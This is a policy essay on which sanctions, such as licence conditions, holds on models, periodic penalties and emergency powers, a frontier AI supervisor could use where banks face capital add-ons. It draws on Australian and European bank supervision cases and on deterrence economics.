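# Sanctions an AI safety supervisor could use in place of capital requirements

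## What a capital add-on does in banking, and why AI developers have no equivalent

When the public body that supervises a bank finds weak governance, or a careless attitude to risk among the bank's staff, one of its usual responses is a capital add-on, which requires the bank to fund more of its business with shareholders' money. Some governments have begun to regulate the companies that build the most capable AI models, and bank supervision is one approach they could follow. But these companies have no capital requirement for a supervisor to raise. An AI safety supervisor, a public body with continuing access to a developer's information and discretion to act on what it finds, would have to rely on other sanctions: licence conditions, fines, orders to hold back a model, limits on training, orders to change governance, and the removal of executives. No country yet has a supervisor with all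 of these powers.

### Frontier developers and supervision

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. During training, computers adjust the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs fit a very large body of data. One complete round of training is called a training run, and a large run occupies many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimal places. Legislators have adopted this measure because they can write it into a statute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's 2025 law on frontier models starts at 10^26. Deployment is the use of a model after training.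 It includes public release and internal deployment, which is a developer's own use of a model before or without releasing it.

Peter Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as public servants having both strong powers to gather information and discretion to act on it. Both come from banking. A bank supervisor can read internal documents, sit in on meetings, interview employees at any level and ask for more whenever something looks odd, all without opening a formal investigation. It can then respond with anything from informal advice to enforcement. For AI, Wills proposes that a legislature bar developers from certain activities, such as training runs above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. The supervisor would start by collecting regular reports and spreading good practice between companies. It would also learn about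 internal deployments that the public cannot see. If it found serious risks, it could delay a deployment, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

Wills acknowledges the drawbacks. Discretion is in tension with the rule of law, companies may not know in advance what will satisfy the supervisor, the supervisor's files become a target for hackers, and officials may grow too deferential to an industry that pays far better than they do. In the longer article behind the post, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, he argues for supervision only in fields where no other kind of regulation can work and where the stakes outweigh the danger of giving officials so much discretion. He thinks frontier AI is such a field.

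Suppose a supervisor finds that the safety team at an AI developer has no real authority and that managers ignore its warnings. Advice may be too weak a response, and revoking the developer's licence may be far too strong. Bank supervisors regularly find similar problems, and part of their response is often to require the bank to hold more capital.

### How bank capital works

Suppose a bank has 100 of loans and bonds, funded by 95 of deposits and other borrowing and 5 of shareholders' money, which is the bank's capital. If borrowers default and the bank loses 3, capital falls to 2 and every depositor still gets paid. If it loses 6, the capital is gone and the last 1 falls on depositors, or on the government that insures them. The bank lends out its capital like the rest of its funding rather than holding it as a cash reserve, but the shareholders who provide it take losses first.

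Shareholders want a higher return than depositors for taking that position, so banks tend to prefer less capital, and regulators set a minimum. A flat minimum would treat a government bond and a speculative loan alike. Regulators therefore give each type of asset a risk weight. Suppose the bank above holds 40 in government bonds with a weight of zero, 40 in home loans with a weight of 35%, and 20 in business loans with a weight of 100%. Its risk-weighted assets are 0 + 14 + 20 = 34, and its capital ratio is

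capital ÷ risk-weighted assets = 5 ÷ 34 ≈ 14.7%.

These weights are illustrative, but the result is not far from reality. The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, and its yearly review found that their risk-weighted assets averaged 33.7% of total assets (*Aggregated results of the 2025 SREP*). Investors and supervisors most closely watch the Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which uses only the best-quality capital, mainly ordinary shares and retained profits.

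A supervisor can require an individual bank to hold more capital than the minimum for all banks. In the euro area this is the Pillar 2 requirement, which covers risks that the general minimum underestimates or misses (ECB, 2025). It is binding, and a breach can have legal consequences. A capital add-on for poor governance is one such bank-specific requirement. The supervisor usually attaches it to operational risk, the risk of loss from failed processes, misconduct or broken systems rather than bad loans. The add-on starts as a sum of money, which is multiplied by 12.5 (1 ÷ 0.08) because the international minimum for total capital is 8% of risk-weighted assets. The result is added to the bank's risk-weighted assets, the denominator of its capital ratio, so the ratio falls even though the bank has not lost anything.

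### Commonwealth Bank, 2018 to 2022

The best-documented use of an add-on against a bad risk culture comes from Australia. In August 2017 the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, announced an inquiry into Commonwealth Bank of Australia after a series of incidents had damaged the bank's reputation. Three outsiders ran the inquiry for about six months. Their report, published on 1 May 2018, concluded that "continued financial success dulled the senses of the institution" (APRA 2018). The panel described complacency, a habit of reacting to trouble instead of anticipating it, and a culture so collegial that people held back criticism. It found that the board and its committees had not pressed managers hard enough on risks outside lending, and that no one at the top was clearly responsible for those risks. Compliance teams lacked money and experience,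 and until a government agency took action against the bank, senior managers' pay was hardly cut when things went wrong.

APRA's chairman called the bank "well-capitalised and financially sound" in the same announcement. APRA still added A$1 billion to the bank's capital requirement and said the add-on would stay until the bank had dealt with the panel's recommendations to APRA's satisfaction. The panel made 35 recommendations, according to the bank's chief executive, quoted by interest.co.nz. The panel called for closer oversight by the board and top executives, stricter accountability with consequences for pay, stronger risk and compliance departments, and a habit of asking whether the bank should do something to its customers, not just whether it could.

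The add-on came with a legal undertaking. Commonwealth Bank had 60 days to agree a repair plan with APRA, with a timetable and an executive responsible for each action (Commonwealth Bank, 2018). An independent reviewer approved by APRA would report to it every three months. APRA approved the plan at the end of June 2018. In November 2020 it halved the add-on, citing the reviewer's latest report and its own checks on risk management, pay and culture, but warned that much work remained before the changes took hold across the group (APRA, 2020). The bank finished the repair work in September 2021 (Commonwealth Bank, 2021), but the remaining A$500 million stayed for another year while it showed that the improvements lasted. APRA removed the add-on on 30 September 2022, almost four and a half years after it began (APRA, 2022).

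The add-on cut Commonwealth Bank's CET1 ratio by 27 basis points (0.27 percentage points) to 9.8%, according to the trade-press report *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*. The ratio fell because the A$1 billion add-on became A$12.5 billion of extra risk-weighted assets, as calculated above. To restore its ratio to roughly 10.1%, the bank would have needed about A$1.25 billion more in capital. If shareholders expect 10% a year and the borrowing they replace costs 4% (both figures are assumptions for illustration), the extra capital would cost about A$75 million a year, which is a small cost for a large bank. When the regulator removed the last half of the add-on, Commonwealth Bank (2022) put the increase in the ratio at 15 basis points.

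It is hard to say how much of the repair the add-on caused. It came with a damning public report, a binding undertaking, a reviewer with a quarterly deadline, and executives named as responsible for specific tasks. Any of these might have led the bank to act without the add-on. A reasonable guess is that the add-on gave the bank's directors a number they had to explain to shareholders every quarter, and that this mattered more than the A$75 million.

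### What the add-on does, judged by later cases

APRA has gone on using the tool, and the later cases make it easier to separate its functions.

Absorbing losses is the official purpose of capital, but it seems to be the least important one here. When APRA raised the add-on for ANZ, another of Australia's largest banks, in 2025, it described the bank as financially sound. It said much the same of two smaller banks in 2026. More capital would help if bad governance led to a large loss, but APRA was not acting out of fear that the banks would run out of money.

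The add-on also costs the bank money for as long as the weakness lasts. The cost grows with the size of the add-on relative to the bank. Broker News' *APRA, AUSTRAC hit Bendigo Bank over AML and risk failings* reported that Bendigo and Adelaide Bank expected an A$50 million add-on to take about 17 basis points off its CET1 ratio. For the much larger Westpac, the same 17 basis points corresponded to A$500 million, according to Martin's *APRA lifts $500m capital add-on as Westpac completes risk overhaul*. A supervisor can thus fit the burden to the bank by choosing the size of the add-on.

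A supervisor can also adjust the size of an add-on in small steps. ANZ's add-on was A$500 million from 2019 and A$750 million from 2024, and APRA raised it to A$1 billion in April 2025 (APRA, 2025). The second increase came after an independent review of misconduct in ANZ's markets business warned that similar failings might exist elsewhere in the bank. APRA's chair said he would not wait for a serious problem to occur before acting.

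A supervisor can impose an add-on quickly and on its own judgement, without first proving an offence in court and before anyone has suffered a loss. APRA imposed a A$500 million add-on on Westpac in July 2019 and another A$500 million that December. The investigation that led to Westpac's formal undertaking came only in 2020. APRA acted faster still in the most recent case. ING's Australian bank told APRA in July 2026 that it had overstated its liquidity (the assets it can quickly turn into cash) for several years. By 3 September, APRA had imposed a A$50 million add-on, a higher liquidity requirement and new licence conditions (APRA 2026). ING had broken a rule, so the case is better evidence of speed than of a supervisor acting on judgement alone.

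Finally, the supervisor removes the add-on once the bank has fixed the problem. APRA removed half of Westpac's add-on in July 2024 and the rest in October 2025 (APRA 2025). It imposed an A$500 million add-on on National Australia Bank in 2019, after asking 36 institutions to assess themselves against the lessons of the Commonwealth Bank inquiry, and FX News Group's *Australian regulator removes NAB’s operational risk capital add-on* reports that this has since been removed too. APRA cut the insurer Allianz's add-on in 2020 and removed it in July 2022, when it was satisfied with Allianz's repair programme. By contrast, a company that has paid a fine has nothing more to gain from fixing the problem, except to avoid another fine.

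Add-ons have not always led banks to fix their problems quickly. ANZ had been carrying its add-on for about six years when APRA found its problems "persistent and prevalent across the bank". A year later, The Business Times' *ANZ Bank’s profit tops estimates on CEO turnaround strategy* put the bank's profit for the half-year to March 2026 at A$3.78 billion, with its shares up more than 20% over twelve months. On the assumptions used above for Commonwealth Bank, an add-on of A$1 billion costs ANZ about 1% of its annual profit. The independent reviewer was still reporting that "competing priorities" got in the way of the repair. Bendigo's case is similar, though shorter. APRA gave it an add-on from January 2026, and by August APRA (2026) had imposed licence conditions as well, because several years of the bank's own repair work had not reached the causes. A bank that can afford an add-on can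 carry it for a long time, which is a concern for anyone hoping to recreate the sanction for companies with far more money than ANZ.

### Bank supervisors never relied on capital alone

In its 2025 review the ECB assessed 105 banks and gave 100 of them "qualitative measures", which are instructions to fix something rather than to hold a certain amount of capital or liquidity. Credit risk accounted for 40% of the measures, internal governance for 17%, capital adequacy for 11% and operational risk for 10%. The measures covered matters such as who sits on a bank's governing bodies and whether its computer systems would keep running in a crisis. The largest internationally important banks received nearly five each on average.

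Capital requirements varied much less from bank to bank. The Pillar 2 requirement averaged about 2.1% of risk-weighted assets, or about 0.7% of total assets at the average risk weight. The CET1 part of the requirement was between 1.1% and 1.4% of risk-weighted assets for the middle half of the banks. A badly run bank and a well-run one may therefore have requirements that differ by a few tenths of a percentage point, while the repairs their supervisor orders can be very different. The ECB does use small add-ons to push for particular repairs, and it gave 10 to 20 basis points each to six banks that had made too little progress in managing loans to heavily indebted companies. But supervisors mostly use instructions to get detailed changes made at a bank.

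This does not always work. Governance scores improved in 2025 but remained below average, and the ECB still found weak boards and poor risk culture. It also issued about 30% fewer new qualitative measures than the year before, which it attributes to a deliberate focus on the most serious weaknesses and to better follow-up.

The legal basis for much of this is Article 104 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive. Extra capital is the first power on its list, and a couple of others deal with provisions for bad loans and with retained profits. Beyond these, the article allows a supervisor to

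- require a bank to strengthen its governance, internal controls and risk management;
- demand a plan, with a deadline, for returning to compliance, and ask for improvements to it;
- restrict the bank's business, operations or network, or ask it to sell off activities that are too risky (in the United States, the Federal Reserve did something comparable when it capped the total assets of Wells Fargo in 2018);
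- require it to reduce the risk in its activities, products and systems, including those it has outsourced;
- limit bonuses as a share of net revenues, where they would weaken its capital;
- restrict or forbid dividends and certain interest payments to investors;
- ask for more reports, or more frequent ones;
- set specific liquidity requirements;
- require additional public disclosure.

Several of these tools don't require a capital ratio. An order to strengthen internal controls or reduce a product's risk would make as much sense for a frontier developer as for a bank. An AI supervisor without a capital add-on would therefore lack one tool out of many, although a particularly useful one.

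### Why the add-on does not carry over

Capital requirements are hard to apply to AI because nobody has risk weights for it. A home loan gets a lower weight than an unsecured business loan because lenders have long records of how often each type defaults and how much they recover. No such record exists for the catastrophes feared from advanced AI, and researchers do not agree on how to measure a model's safety. FLOP would not work as a weight because it measures only the size of a training run, and two models of the same size may have very different safeguards.

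This objection is weaker than it looks, because APRA's add-ons plainly rest on judgement. They come in round numbers, and APRA had no formula for converting complacency into A$1 billion. An AI supervisor could also use its judgement to choose a round number.

A capital add-on raises a minimum ratio that a bank already has, that investors follow, and that carries legal consequences if the bank falls below it. AI developers have no such minimum to raise. Banks also run on borrowed money, so an order to use more equity forces them to give up cheaper funding. A developer that has raised most of its money by selling shares has little cheap debt to give up. An opinion article in Common Dreams, citing press reports, says that Anthropic is preparing a share offering of more than $100 billion at a valuation near $2 trillion. An order to add $1 billion of equity would amount to less than 1% of what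 such a company already plans to raise. And since capital is funding, not a locked-up reserve, the company could spend the money on chips the next day.

The more basic problem is that capital protects outsiders less directly from an AI developer's risks than from a bank's. When a bank takes bad risks, the losses normally appear first on its own balance sheet, as loans that borrowers fail to repay. Outsiders suffer mainly if those losses use up the capital, so more capital protects them directly. If someone uses an AI model to build a weapon, or a model causes great damage without anyone intending it, the harm falls on outsiders at once. It reaches the developer's balance sheet only if victims sue and win, and then only up to what the company owns. Shareholders can lose no more than they have invested. Their stake still has some value as a deterrent, because the owners of a company worth $2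 trillion have a lot to lose. But much of that value would probably vanish in the same disaster that gave rise to the claims, leaving little to compensate the victims.

### Insurance and bonds

Two existing instruments come closest to a capital requirement. One is compulsory insurance, under which a developer would have to buy cover for harm to third parties up to a fixed amount. The insurer would set the premium according to its view of the risk, so a private market would in effect produce the missing risk weights. The insurer might also inspect the company and charge more if it found weak controls.

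Compulsory insurance could work reasonably well for moderate harms. Insurers know how to handle, or could learn to handle, a faulty model that causes financial losses to hundreds of customers. Large harms would be harder to insure because insurers price from past losses, and there are hardly any. Insurers also depend on claims arriving more or less independently, while a single flaw in a widely used model could produce claims from every customer in the same week. They would respond by capping the cover, so the largest losses would remain uninsured. The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor operators to buy the private cover that is available, makes them share a further layer of liability, and caps the total. Insurance would also let the insurer, rather than the supervisor, set the price of bad governance. A supervisor that had just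 discovered a weakness could require more cover, but it could not make insurers charge much for it.

A posted bond keeps the decision with the supervisor. The developer deposits money or safe securities with a public body, cannot use them while they are held there, and forfeits some or all of them if it causes harm or breaks its obligations. A bond looks more like APRA's add-on than insurance does, because the supervisor could set it at a modest level, raise it after finding a weakness, and return the increase once the developer fixed it.

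A bond would have to be very large to matter to the richest developers. At the same illustrative rates as before, a bond of $1 billion in government securities costs its owner $60 million a year in forgone returns, which a company that can raise $100 billion will barely notice. To cost $3 billion a year, the bond would have to be $50 billion. A legislature could require that much, but only the richest developers could post it, so the requirement would probably entrench them. Even $50 billion would not pay for a disaster on the scale that the companies themselves describe. Forfeiture also gives a company a reason to hide the failures that a supervisor most needs to hear about, since an honest report might cost it the deposit.

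The Common Dreams article points out that liability insurance, bonds, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is false for a catastrophe. It still proposes insurance and compensation funds as conditions of a federal licence, together with independent testing and a power to pause training or deployment. Insurance and compensation funds seem well suited to being licence conditions alongside these other measures. They can compensate people for accidents that money can repair, and they give a supervisor some extra leverage, but they do not replace the capital add-on.

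### What a substitute must supply

A substitute, or more likely several sanctions together, has to do the following.

- It has to cost the developer something it cares about for as long as the weakness lasts. A periodic penalty payment, which accrues for each day of non-compliance, is one way to do this. For a company with almost unlimited access to money, lost time or lost computing power may hurt more.
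- The supervisor has to be able to start small and increase the pressure in steps, so that it need not choose between advice and closing the company down.
- It has to be quick, and available on the strength of a supervisor's judgement about governance or culture, before anyone has come to harm.
- It has to end when the developer has made the repair and someone independent has checked it. The developer should know from the beginning what the repair consists of.
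- It has to work on the company as a whole. A weak safety culture affects every model the developer trains, and a measure against one product leaves the cause in place.
- In place of absorbing losses, it has to be able to prevent them. Some sanction in the set must let the supervisor stop a training run or a deployment, internal deployment included, before the damage occurs.

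## What makes a sanction credible

When a supervisor orders a frontier developer to do something, the developer can comply or risk a sanction. The sanction is credible if the developer expects the supervisor to impose it and the courts to uphold it, and if it would harm the developer more than complying would. Very large sanctions often lack credibility because nobody expects the supervisor to use them.

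### Becker's condition

The usual starting point is an economic theory of crime. Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and money in other ways. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and other white-collar offences as well as robbery, so it extends easily to companies.

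Let G be the gain from a breach, p the probability of a sanction and f the size of the sanction. A developer that escapes the sanction keeps G, and one that does not escape keeps G − f. On average the breach brings in

(1 − p) × G + p × (G − f) = G − p × f.

A developer that cares only about the average sanction will comply if p × f > G, where p is the probability of the sanction, f is its size, and G is the gain from not complying.

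Suppose a developer must finish safety tests before releasing a new model. The tests will take another month, and releasing now would earn the developer an extra $400 million, mostly from customers who would otherwise sign up with a rival. The supervisor has an 80% chance of discovering that the tests were unfinished. If it does, it has a 50% chance of imposing a fine, which then has a 75% chance of surviving an appeal. The developer's chance of paying a fine is therefore 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 30%. A $1 billion fine has an expected cost of only $300 million, so the developer releases early. To deter it, the fine would have to exceed $400 million ÷ 0.3, or about $1.33 billion.

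Better detection alone would not make the $1 billion fine credible. Even if the supervisor always discovered the unfinished tests, the overall probability would rise only to 37.5%, short of the 40% needed. A supervisor whose staff read the company's internal documents will probably be good at detection anyway. It is more likely to be weak in its willingness to act and its record in court.

The fine has to be so large partly because the developer keeps the $400 million whether or not it pays the fine. An order to withdraw the model until the tests are complete would take away much of that gain.

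In Becker's analysis, doubling the probability of punishment deters an offender who cares only about the average punishment as much as doubling its severity does. Judges often hold that certainty matters more than severity, but Becker showed that this is true only of offenders who enjoy taking risks. American data on crimes such as burglary and car theft seemed consistent with offenders who enjoy risk, but those data are weak evidence about companies.

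If offenders do care only about averages, the theory implies that a government could save money by catching hardly anyone and imposing enormous fines on those it did catch. Police and courts cost money, while a fine costs society almost nothing because it only moves money from one party to another. The government could deter the developer above with a 1% chance of a fine of just over $40 billion. But companies have limited wealth, and supervisors do not carry out every threat they make.

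### A company can lose only what it owns

A party is "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay everything that a court orders it to pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. Similarly, in Shavell's example, an electric utility with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because it can lose only the $100 million.

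A developer can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, but this limit would rarely matter for a breach like the early release. A developer worth $500 billion can pay a $1.33 billion fine. But some developers may believe that the first company to build a sufficiently powerful model will dominate the market for years, and for them the gain from a month's lead could be enormous. If the chance of a sanction is 30%, even a fine of $500 billion would outweigh only gains below 0.3 × $500 billion = $150 billion.

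The problem is worse when the supervisor wants the developer to take account of the harm it might cause. Suppose the developer's models have a 0.2% chance each year of causing an accident that costs the public $10 trillion, and an extra safety programme costing $800 million a year would halve that chance. The programme is worth 0.1% × $10 trillion = $10 billion a year to the public, so the developer should run it. But the developer can lose at most $500 billion, so the programme saves it only 0.1% × $500 billion = $500 million a year, and it will not run a programme that costs more than it saves.

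In Shavell's notation, x is the cost of taking care, p(x) is the probability of an accident given that care, ℓ is the loss and y is the injurer's assets. The socially optimal x minimises x + p(x)ℓ. An injurer who considers only their own average cost minimises x + p(x)y instead, and takes too little care whenever y is well below ℓ.

This calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any accident it causes. Shavell found that the problem is smaller under a negligence rule, which makes the company pay only if it took less care than the law requires. If the law required the safety programme, a developer that ran it would avoid liability and save the whole 0.2% × $500 billion = $1 billion a year, so the programme would be worth its cost. A supervisor may therefore do better to punish breaches of a stated duty than to punish harm. However, a programme costing $1.2 billion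 would still cost the developer more than it saved, even though it would be worth far more than that to the public.

Shavell considers several remedies, including compulsory insurance and liability for parties connected with the injurer, such as a parent company. The remedy closest to bank capital is a minimum level of assets, which Shavell (2005) revisits. A party whose assets at least match the harm it might cause has the right incentives when deciding whether to engage in the activity and how much care to take. No developer could meet a minimum of $10 trillion. A lower minimum still shuts out firms that could pay for the average loss but not for the worst one, as Shavell pointed out in 1986.

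The other remedies regulate conduct or punish individuals. Direct safety regulation makes a company take precautions before it may carry on an activity, regardless of how much it owns, but it works only as well as the regulator understands the risk. Criminal penalties can influence people who would not change course to protect the company's assets, although prison is expensive for society. Shavell suggests that some combination would work best. For AI, this is a strong reason not to rely on fines alone, and to give the supervisor powers over releases, training and individual executives.

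### The supervisor must be willing to carry out the threat

A larger sanction may be less likely to be imposed, although Becker's formula treats the probability and size of a sanction as separate numbers. Once a company has defied a threat, the supervisor will back down if carrying it out would do more damage to the supervisor or the public than giving way. A company that can predict this will ignore the threat.

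Becker multiplied the cost of each punishment to the offender by a coefficient, b, to get its cost to society. For fines, b is about zero. For most other punishments, including prison and probation, b is greater than one because other people bear costs too. Revoking a developer's licence would likewise harm its customers, who would lose a service they had built into their work.

Suppose that revoking the licence of the developer with the unfinished tests would cost the company $300 billion and the public $50 billion, as hospitals, software firms and government offices lost their AI systems overnight. Backing down would cost the public $5 billion, through the extra risk from the untested model and the supervisor's loss of authority over other developers. A supervisor that cares about the public will back down. If it could instead order the developer to withdraw the new model for two months,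 customers would go back to the previous model, at a cost to the public of perhaps $1 billion. That is less than the cost of backing down, so the supervisor would issue the order.

The table below compares these sanctions with the $1 billion fine. All the figures are invented. The hold has a higher probability of being imposed than the fine because the supervisor needs to show only that the tests are unfinished, not that anyone deserves punishment.

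| Sanction | Cost to the developer | Chance that it happens and survives appeal | Expected cost | Outweighs the $400 million gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | $1 billion | 30% | $300 million | No |
| Two-month hold on the new model | $800 million | 60% | $480 million | Yes |
| Revocation of the licence | $300 billion | 0.1% | $300 million | No |

The hold is the cheapest of the three for the developer, and the only one that deters it.

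The result for revocation depends heavily on the assumed probability. If the developer put the chance of revocation at 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the expected cost would be $600 million and revocation would deter it too. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities, and the power's existence alone might well frighten a board. The argument against relying on revocation is that a company has no reason to put the chance above zero if it knows the supervisor would always lose by revoking.

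Credibility also depends on the supervisor's own interests, which may differ from the public's. In *Slow-Burning Risks*, a paper on European bank supervision, Angeloni and Claessens observe that supervisors run more legal and reputational risk when they act on what might happen than when they act on what already has. People seldom credit them for preventing a crisis but blame them heavily when one occurs. An AI supervisor that delayed a popular model would immediately face complaints from the developer and its customers, and might never be able to prove that it had prevented any harm.

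A legislature can make severe threats more believable by writing a law that triggers a sanction automatically, although this removes the discretion that supervision depends on. It can also require developers to plan how customers would move to another service, which would reduce the harm to the public from a long suspension. A supervisor may also carry out one threat despite the harm it causes, so that other companies believe the next. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, each case would be highly visible, but the supervisor would have few chances to build a reputation. Severe sanctions are even less likely where the government itself depends on the developer.

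### The enforcement pyramid

If both very mild and very severe sanctions have problems, a supervisor can start with mild ones and move up. Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, gave this idea its best-known form in their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, since most companies will cooperate. If persuasion fails, it issues a warning, then moves up through civil penalties, criminal penalties and licence suspension to revocation at the narrow top. A company that starts to cooperate can expect milder treatment again.

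The pyramid saves money, because talking to a company costs less than suing it, and it avoids antagonising companies that meant to comply. It also makes the regulator's threats more credible. Companies know that a regulator whose only serious power is revocation will hardly ever use it, whereas a regulator with several intermediate sanctions can nearly always credibly threaten the next one. By the time the regulator reaches a severe sanction, it also has a record of chances that the company refused, which makes the sanction easier to defend in court and in public.

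Critics have questioned whether regulators can or should move up the pyramid one level at a time. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that competition or industry culture may shape a company's conduct more than pressure from the regulator does, in which case moving up a level may achieve little. That seems a real danger in AI, where developers race one another to release models. Christine Parker, in *The "Compliance Trap"* (2006), studied Australia's competition regulator and found a political difficulty with tough enforcement, which works partly by telling a company that it has done something wrong. If business and politicians do not accept that message, they may turn on the regulator, and a regulator that softens its approach to avoid this loses much of its influence.

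### How the ECB escalates

The ECB applies a version of this approach to the banks it supervises. In an ECB interview, *Frank Elderson* (2026), the Executive Board member described an "escalation ladder" that runs from discussion with the bank, through letters without legal force, to binding formal letters. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, if the bank then misses a notified deadline, periodic penalty payments start to accrue.

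The fullest test so far concerns climate risk. The ECB published its expectations in 2020, asked banks to assess themselves in 2021 and reviewed the results in 2022. It then sent each bank a letter setting deadlines for that bank, as Disruption Banking reported. The ECB issued 32 binding decisions to banks that missed the deadlines or did poor work. By February 2026, all but two of about 110 banks had reached an acceptable standard without a penalty, Elderson said, though the ECB was still assessing the banks that had received the later decisions.

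This is good evidence that a supervisor can get most companies to act with the lower steps of a ladder, even if it comes from an official judging his own institution's work. But the ECB moved up the ladder slowly. The second bank to pay was Crédit Agricole. Gazeta Prawna's *7,5 mln euro za opóźnienie* reports that the ECB's binding decision came in February 2024, with a deadline at the end of May, and that the bank missed the deadline by 75 days. The penalty was €7.55 million, or about €100,000 a day. The ECB announced it in February 2026, roughly 20 months after the deadline and more than five years after it first published its expectations. The late announcement probably mattered less than the late start, since a bank under a daily penalty knows the amount is growing before the total is announced.

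Some weaknesses remain even under this much pressure. International regulators issued principles in 2013 on how banks should collect and report data about their risks, and many banks still did not meet them more than a decade later. In Forvis Mazars' *European Central Bank (ECB) interview*, the ECB's Patrick Montagner promised more pressure, including periodic penalties if the weaknesses persisted. About a year later, Elderson said that too many banks were still moving too slowly, but there were steps to go through before penalties.

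The ECB has tried to speed up its supervision. Lambert (2024), in *Supervisory changes to assess bank risk and calculate capital add-ons*, reported that the ECB planned to make more use of binding instructions and periodic penalties when banks fail to fix known weaknesses. After banks complained that they received too many findings to know which to fix first, the ECB also began sorting them into four grades of seriousness and now actively pursues only the top two. An AI supervisor could grade its findings from the beginning, but it would need a shorter timetable than the ECB's because a developer may replace its most capable model several times in five years.

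### If the first serious failure is irreversible

Escalation assumes that the regulator can learn from one breach before the next. This is reasonable for most bank weaknesses, which can persist for another six months without ruining anyone. It is a bad assumption if the first serious failure could kill many people, or if the developer could permanently lose control of a model. Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky argued in *Smart Regulation* (1998) that a graduated response may come too late where a mistake could be catastrophic or permanent. Baldwin and Black similarly thought that regulators of catastrophic risks may have to go straight to the upper levels of the pyramid.

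A supervisor would do best to combine a ladder of escalating sanctions with emergency powers. It could use the ladder for weak governance, poor record-keeping or a safety team without authority, and the emergency powers to stop a release or training run at once when it has evidence of immediate danger. Regulators in other industries have both. An aviation regulator, for example, can spend years pressing an airline to improve its maintenance, but it can also ground an aircraft immediately.

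An emergency hold is easiest to defend before release. At the earlier rate of $400 million a month, a two-week hold would cost the developer about $200 million, and no customer would yet depend on the model. If the hold lowered the chance of a $10 trillion accident by more than 1 in 50,000, the expected harm it prevented would exceed that cost. But a supervisor could use the same arithmetic to justify holding back any model for any length of time, by imagining a large enough disaster. A law granting this power should therefore require specific evidence of danger, make the hold expire after a short period unless the supervisor renews it, and give the developer a quick hearing before a judge.

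Emergency powers only partly solve this problem. The supervisor has to recognise the emergency, and a developer with weak governance is likely to be bad at noticing and reporting one. Moving slowly up the ladder of sanctions therefore makes the emergency power less reliable too. A supervisor should be able to start higher up when a weakness affects how the company detects danger, or when the company has ignored earlier orders. Ayres and Braithwaite's approach does not require a regulator to start at the bottom every time.

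### Five tests for a sanction

The requirements for replacing a capital add-on already include cost, speed, adjustability and reversibility. A fifth is that the supervisor would actually carry out the sanction it threatens.

1. Cost to the company: whether the sanction would cost the developer more than it gains from the breach, after allowing for the chance that it escapes.
2. Speed: how long the supervisor needs to get from discovering a weakness to imposing something that the developer feels. A sanction that takes two years may arrive after the developer has retired the model concerned.
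3. Adjustability: whether the supervisor can increase or reduce the sanction in small steps.
4. Reversibility: how completely the supervisor can undo the sanction after a repair, or after its own mistake. It can return a deposit in full, but it cannot give back a lead over a rival.
5. Likelihood of being used and upheld: whether the supervisor would really go ahead, given the cost to the public and to itself, and whether the sanction would survive in court. Speed can work against this test, because a supervisor that acts within days has had less time to gather evidence and hear the company's side.

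## Licences and the conditions attached to them

Many of the sanctions an AI safety supervisor could use work best if the developer needs a licence, which is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. A bank needs a licence to take deposits, and under several recent proposals a developer would need one to train or release a frontier model. The licensing authority can refuse a licence, attach conditions to it, or take it away.

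Registration is weaker than licensing. A company that registers tells the government who it is and what it does, but the registrar normally has to accept anyone who fills in the form correctly. Approval of a single model goes further, since the government can keep an unsafe model off the market, but it gives the government little control over the company between one model and the next. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the company wants to keep it, and even a signed contract has this problem to some degree. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes contracts as a way to begin supervising AI laboratories, but concedes that a laboratory facing a halt to years of work could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper expects lasting oversight of the most powerful systems to need a statute, with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

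A legislature can require a licence for each activity, such as a training run, or for the company as a whole. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) criticises rules aimed at single models, because powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software and hardware. A company licence is also suited to addressing a weak safety culture, which is not confined to one model.

### From a condition to revocation

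Once a developer needs a licence, the supervisor has several options short of revoking it. It can add a condition, such as a duty to submit test results before each release. It can narrow the licence so that the developer may keep running its present models but not release new ones. It can also suspend the licence until the developer fixes the problem. If the supervisor revokes the licence, the developer has to stop and apply again.

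A licence also shifts the burden of proof from the supervisor to the developer. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early proposal by researchers from AI companies, universities and think tanks, contrasted licensing with penalties that follow a breach. To impose a fine, a supervisor has to show that the company did something wrong. A licensed developer has to keep showing that it meets the safety standards, and it can lose its licence if it stops doing so.

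*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) also treats permission as something a company must keep earning. Under its scheme, the authority could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the company's evidence proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators updated their thresholds. Most of these grounds require no harm, but none covers governance or culture. A supervisor limited by statute to these grounds could do nothing about managers ignoring a safety team unless the neglect also led to an incident or a false report. A licensing law for frontier AI should therefore name weak governance as a ground for action. Australia's bank supervisor already uses licence conditions to address weak governance, as it did with Bendigo and Adelaide Bank.

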